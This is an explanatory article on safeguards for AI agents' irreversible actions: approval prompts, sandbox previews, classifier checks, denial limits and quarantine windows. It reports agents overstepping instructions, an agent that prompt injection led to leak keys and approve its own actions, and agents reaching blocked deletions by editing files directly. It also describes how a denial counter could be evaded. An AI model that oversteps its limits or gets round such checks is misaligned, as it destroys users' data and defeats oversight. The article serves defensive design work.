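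In a study with 12 users, six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to reverse. Several wanted to approve payments. Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the prototype, and none worked with its normal settings. Those settings include a sandbox and a separate browser without the user's passwords, so the result doesn't show how much the approval step contributed. With the protections switched off, planted instructions got the agent to send out private keys and even to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions, so an approval screen is useful only if the agent can't operate it.

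*POLAR* (2026) uses a score instead of a label. It looks for a later step that would reverse an action and gives a compensating step, such as a refund, the score

w(1 − l)

where w is the weight attached to the rule linking the two steps and l is the weight of what the compensation fails to recover. An action with an outside effect, or one that uses something up for good, scores zero. If reversal is possible only within some limit, the step scores w while the limit holds and zero afterwards. This would suit a recycle bin that empties after 30 days.

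### When undoing destroys something else

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo procedures work. In one test, an agent edited a file, then someone else changed a different paragraph. In all four test files, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work. When both edits affected the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

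Databases had the same problem. After an agent created a table and someone added a row, deleting the table restored the database to exactly its earlier state but also erased the new row. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the cases don't measure how often undoing fails. They still show that a company should test recovery before it lets a gate rely on an undo command and skip a review. In the cleanup job, for example, staff might recreate a missing customer record before anyone restores the original. The restoration would then overwrite whatever they had added.

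### Running the command before approving it

A tool's label can't show what a particular command will do. "make clean" deletes temporary files in one software project and could delete the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to keep its changes. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there. It then gives a language model a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read and any attempts to use the network. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

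Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 tasks in which an obvious solution does harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of the others. They then hid a deletion or an overwrite inside a tool that looked harmless, and paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a safe one that had the same request and command. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, against at least 35.3% for the other systems. It blocked 1% of the safe tasks. Systems that judged only the text couldn't tell the dangerous task from the safe one in each pair. Each system attempted each task once, and the researchers built the second set of tasks themselves.

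The design also handles missing information sensibly. The report shows whether the command timed out and how many events are missing from the report. The model is instructed not to treat the absence of a recorded effect as proof of safety, the mistake the cleanup job's gate made with the empty list of legal holds.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment, so Caper blocks outgoing connections while the command runs. This means Caper can't preview a deletion on a remote service. With Railway's API, it would have recorded an attempt to connect, but not the loss of a database.

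*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a related design, YoloFS, that leaves the final decision to the user. It holds all of an agent's file changes in a staging area, and the user reviews the remaining changes once, at the end of the session, before making them permanent. She judges actual changes to her files instead of guessing what each command will do. But a long session could leave her with a long list of changes, and she might skim it as she would have skimmed prompts to approve each command.

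### A second check by machine

Another way to reduce human reviews is to have software recheck the actions it blocks. Anthropic described such a pipeline for Claude Code in March 2026. A fast first check outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a slower check reasons through the same input and can allow the action.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
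|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check runs only on what the first has blocked, so it can remove false alarms but can't find anything the first check missed. Adding it reduces interruptions but increases misses.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and one more miss would raise the rate by almost two percentage points. The sample also leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

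Suppose the cleanup job used a classifier with these error rates. The second check would release 8.1% of the correct deletions, saving $20 each, and 10.4% of the wrong ones, at $10,000 each. It would save money only if

0.104 × q × 10,000 < 0.081 × (1 − q) × 20

which holds when fewer than about 1 in 640 proposed deletions are wrong. With 18 wrong deletions in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the job would be slightly over that limit. Among old scans with a q of 5%, the second check would cost about $52 per record and save $1.54. A coding agent can afford a lenient second check because most of its actions are harmless and many are reversible. For permanent deletions, the stricter first check may be the better one to use.

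In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change isn't consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure.

Unclear instructions also led to errors in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that deliberately left open which items to change or how far to go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all changes never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project without a check. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it examined and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and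 colleagues note that this workload is very different from ordinary use, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

The miss rate was highest, at 93%, for tasks to clean up leftover files and resources. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly. A deletion gate would have the same gap if a program could blank out a record without calling the delete function.

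More information can improve a check without adding reviews. In a later exercise, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about the environment it protects. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Before a command runs that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now also receives information about which changes the command would affect.

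### From 10,000 actions to three questions

OpenAI's figures show how much such layers can reduce the number of requests. In the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 led to requests for review. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the seven denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

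Most of the reduction in reviews comes from the sandbox, which limits the possible damage before anyone judges a command. So OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for example by giving the agent a folder for temporary files or allowing a specific command, such as one that runs a project's tests. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" would be too broad.

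The snapshot counts interruptions but doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right. In separate tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It denied 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to try to run code or steal data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed the remaining cases mostly because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that their own researchers often agreed.

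A user who gets three questions instead of 720 has more time for each, and every question comes with a stated objection. Both should help, because people often miss problems that are very rare. But she no longer sees the actions the reviewer approves, so she can't correct its misses.

### Denials, retries and when to stop

Codex and Claude Code both let the agent try a safer way after a denial, so false alarms do little harm. According to Anthropic, a wrongly blocked action usually leads to just one retry, but if a denial ended the session, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem in long tasks. Instead of deleting files, for example, the agent might move them to an archive or list them for the user to delete.

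Retries also give a dangerous plan more chances. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and judged each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The real figure is probably lower because a classifier tends to judge similar attempts alike, but the estimate shows why denials need a limit. Claude Code stops after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user to approve actions manually. In the March version, it ended the run if no user was present. OpenAI's Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews of that turn.

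Codex resets its count of consecutive denials after any other outcome, so an agent that mixed forbidden attempts with harmless requests could continue until it reached the second limit. For irreversible operations, a designer could keep a separate count of attempts at the same result, so that two refused deletions of one database would stop the agent.

Independent false alarms would almost never trigger the limit of three, because at a rate of 0.4% the probability of three in a row is about 1 in 16 million. A person who gets a request when the limit is reached therefore has good reason to take it seriously, unless the classifier keeps misjudging the same harmless action.

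Individual denials are weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of a denial.

Anthropic's auto mode classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A company could treat permanent deletion the same way. Users would be less likely to approve a deletion by reflex, because these steps take more effort than clicking "approve".

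### Quarantine before deletion

The cleanup job could have an undo window too. The gate would move a record to a quarantine folder for 30 days, and the job would delete it only if nobody had asked for it by then. During that time, the record meets the conditions for R1 if the company can restore it and nobody outside is affected, but the final deletion is still R4.

Let s be the share of wrongly quarantined records that someone misses in time. If storage costs $20 a year, 30 days cost about $1.60, and the expected cost per record is roughly

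1.60 + q(1 − s)L

For old scans with a q of 5%, quarantine costs less than the $19 cost of keeping the records only if s is above about 96.5%. A reviewer would need an equally high hit rate. Few people will look for a supplier contract in any given month, so the company should keep these scans. For timeouts with a q of 0.2%, quarantine costs less than the $5 review if s is above about 83%, and it needs no reviewer.

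The evidence for undo windows comes from accidents, not experiments. In PocketOS's accident, the founder noticed within minutes. A company could estimate s by quarantining copies of records it knows people use, keeping the originals immediately recoverable, and counting how many requests arrive. It would have to cut off access to the records during the test, as Zalando does.

A quarantine also needs protection from the program whose mistakes it guards against. If the cleanup job or an agent can empty the folder, a second mistaken command can permanently delete the records.

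### Capacity limits and planted items

Some actions will still need human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends limiting how many reviews each person does in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. The organization using the agents would track how long requests wait, how much time reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the system. If the load exceeds the limit, the organization should slow the work down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

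These are recommendations, and the support for a fixed limit comes mainly from simulations such as Turan's, which rely on assumptions about how quickly reviewers get worse. The low-risk version is still easy to adopt for deletions, which can wait more easily than an agent's urgent repairs. If the cleanup job's reviewer can handle 60 records a day, the job can leave the rest in place until she has time.

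The Gradient Institute's report also recommends testing reviewers with planted mistakes, as Evans and colleagues did with radiologists. There is better evidence that this method measures reviewers' performance than that it improves it. When the mistakes come from past work, the report suggests first having people judge them with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

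Measuring a reviewer's hit rate precisely takes many planted records. At two a day, the cleanup job's reviewer would need about nine weeks to catch the 90 or so in a row that would establish a hit rate of 97%. But if she misses five of the first ten, the company will know within a week to stop sending her old scans.
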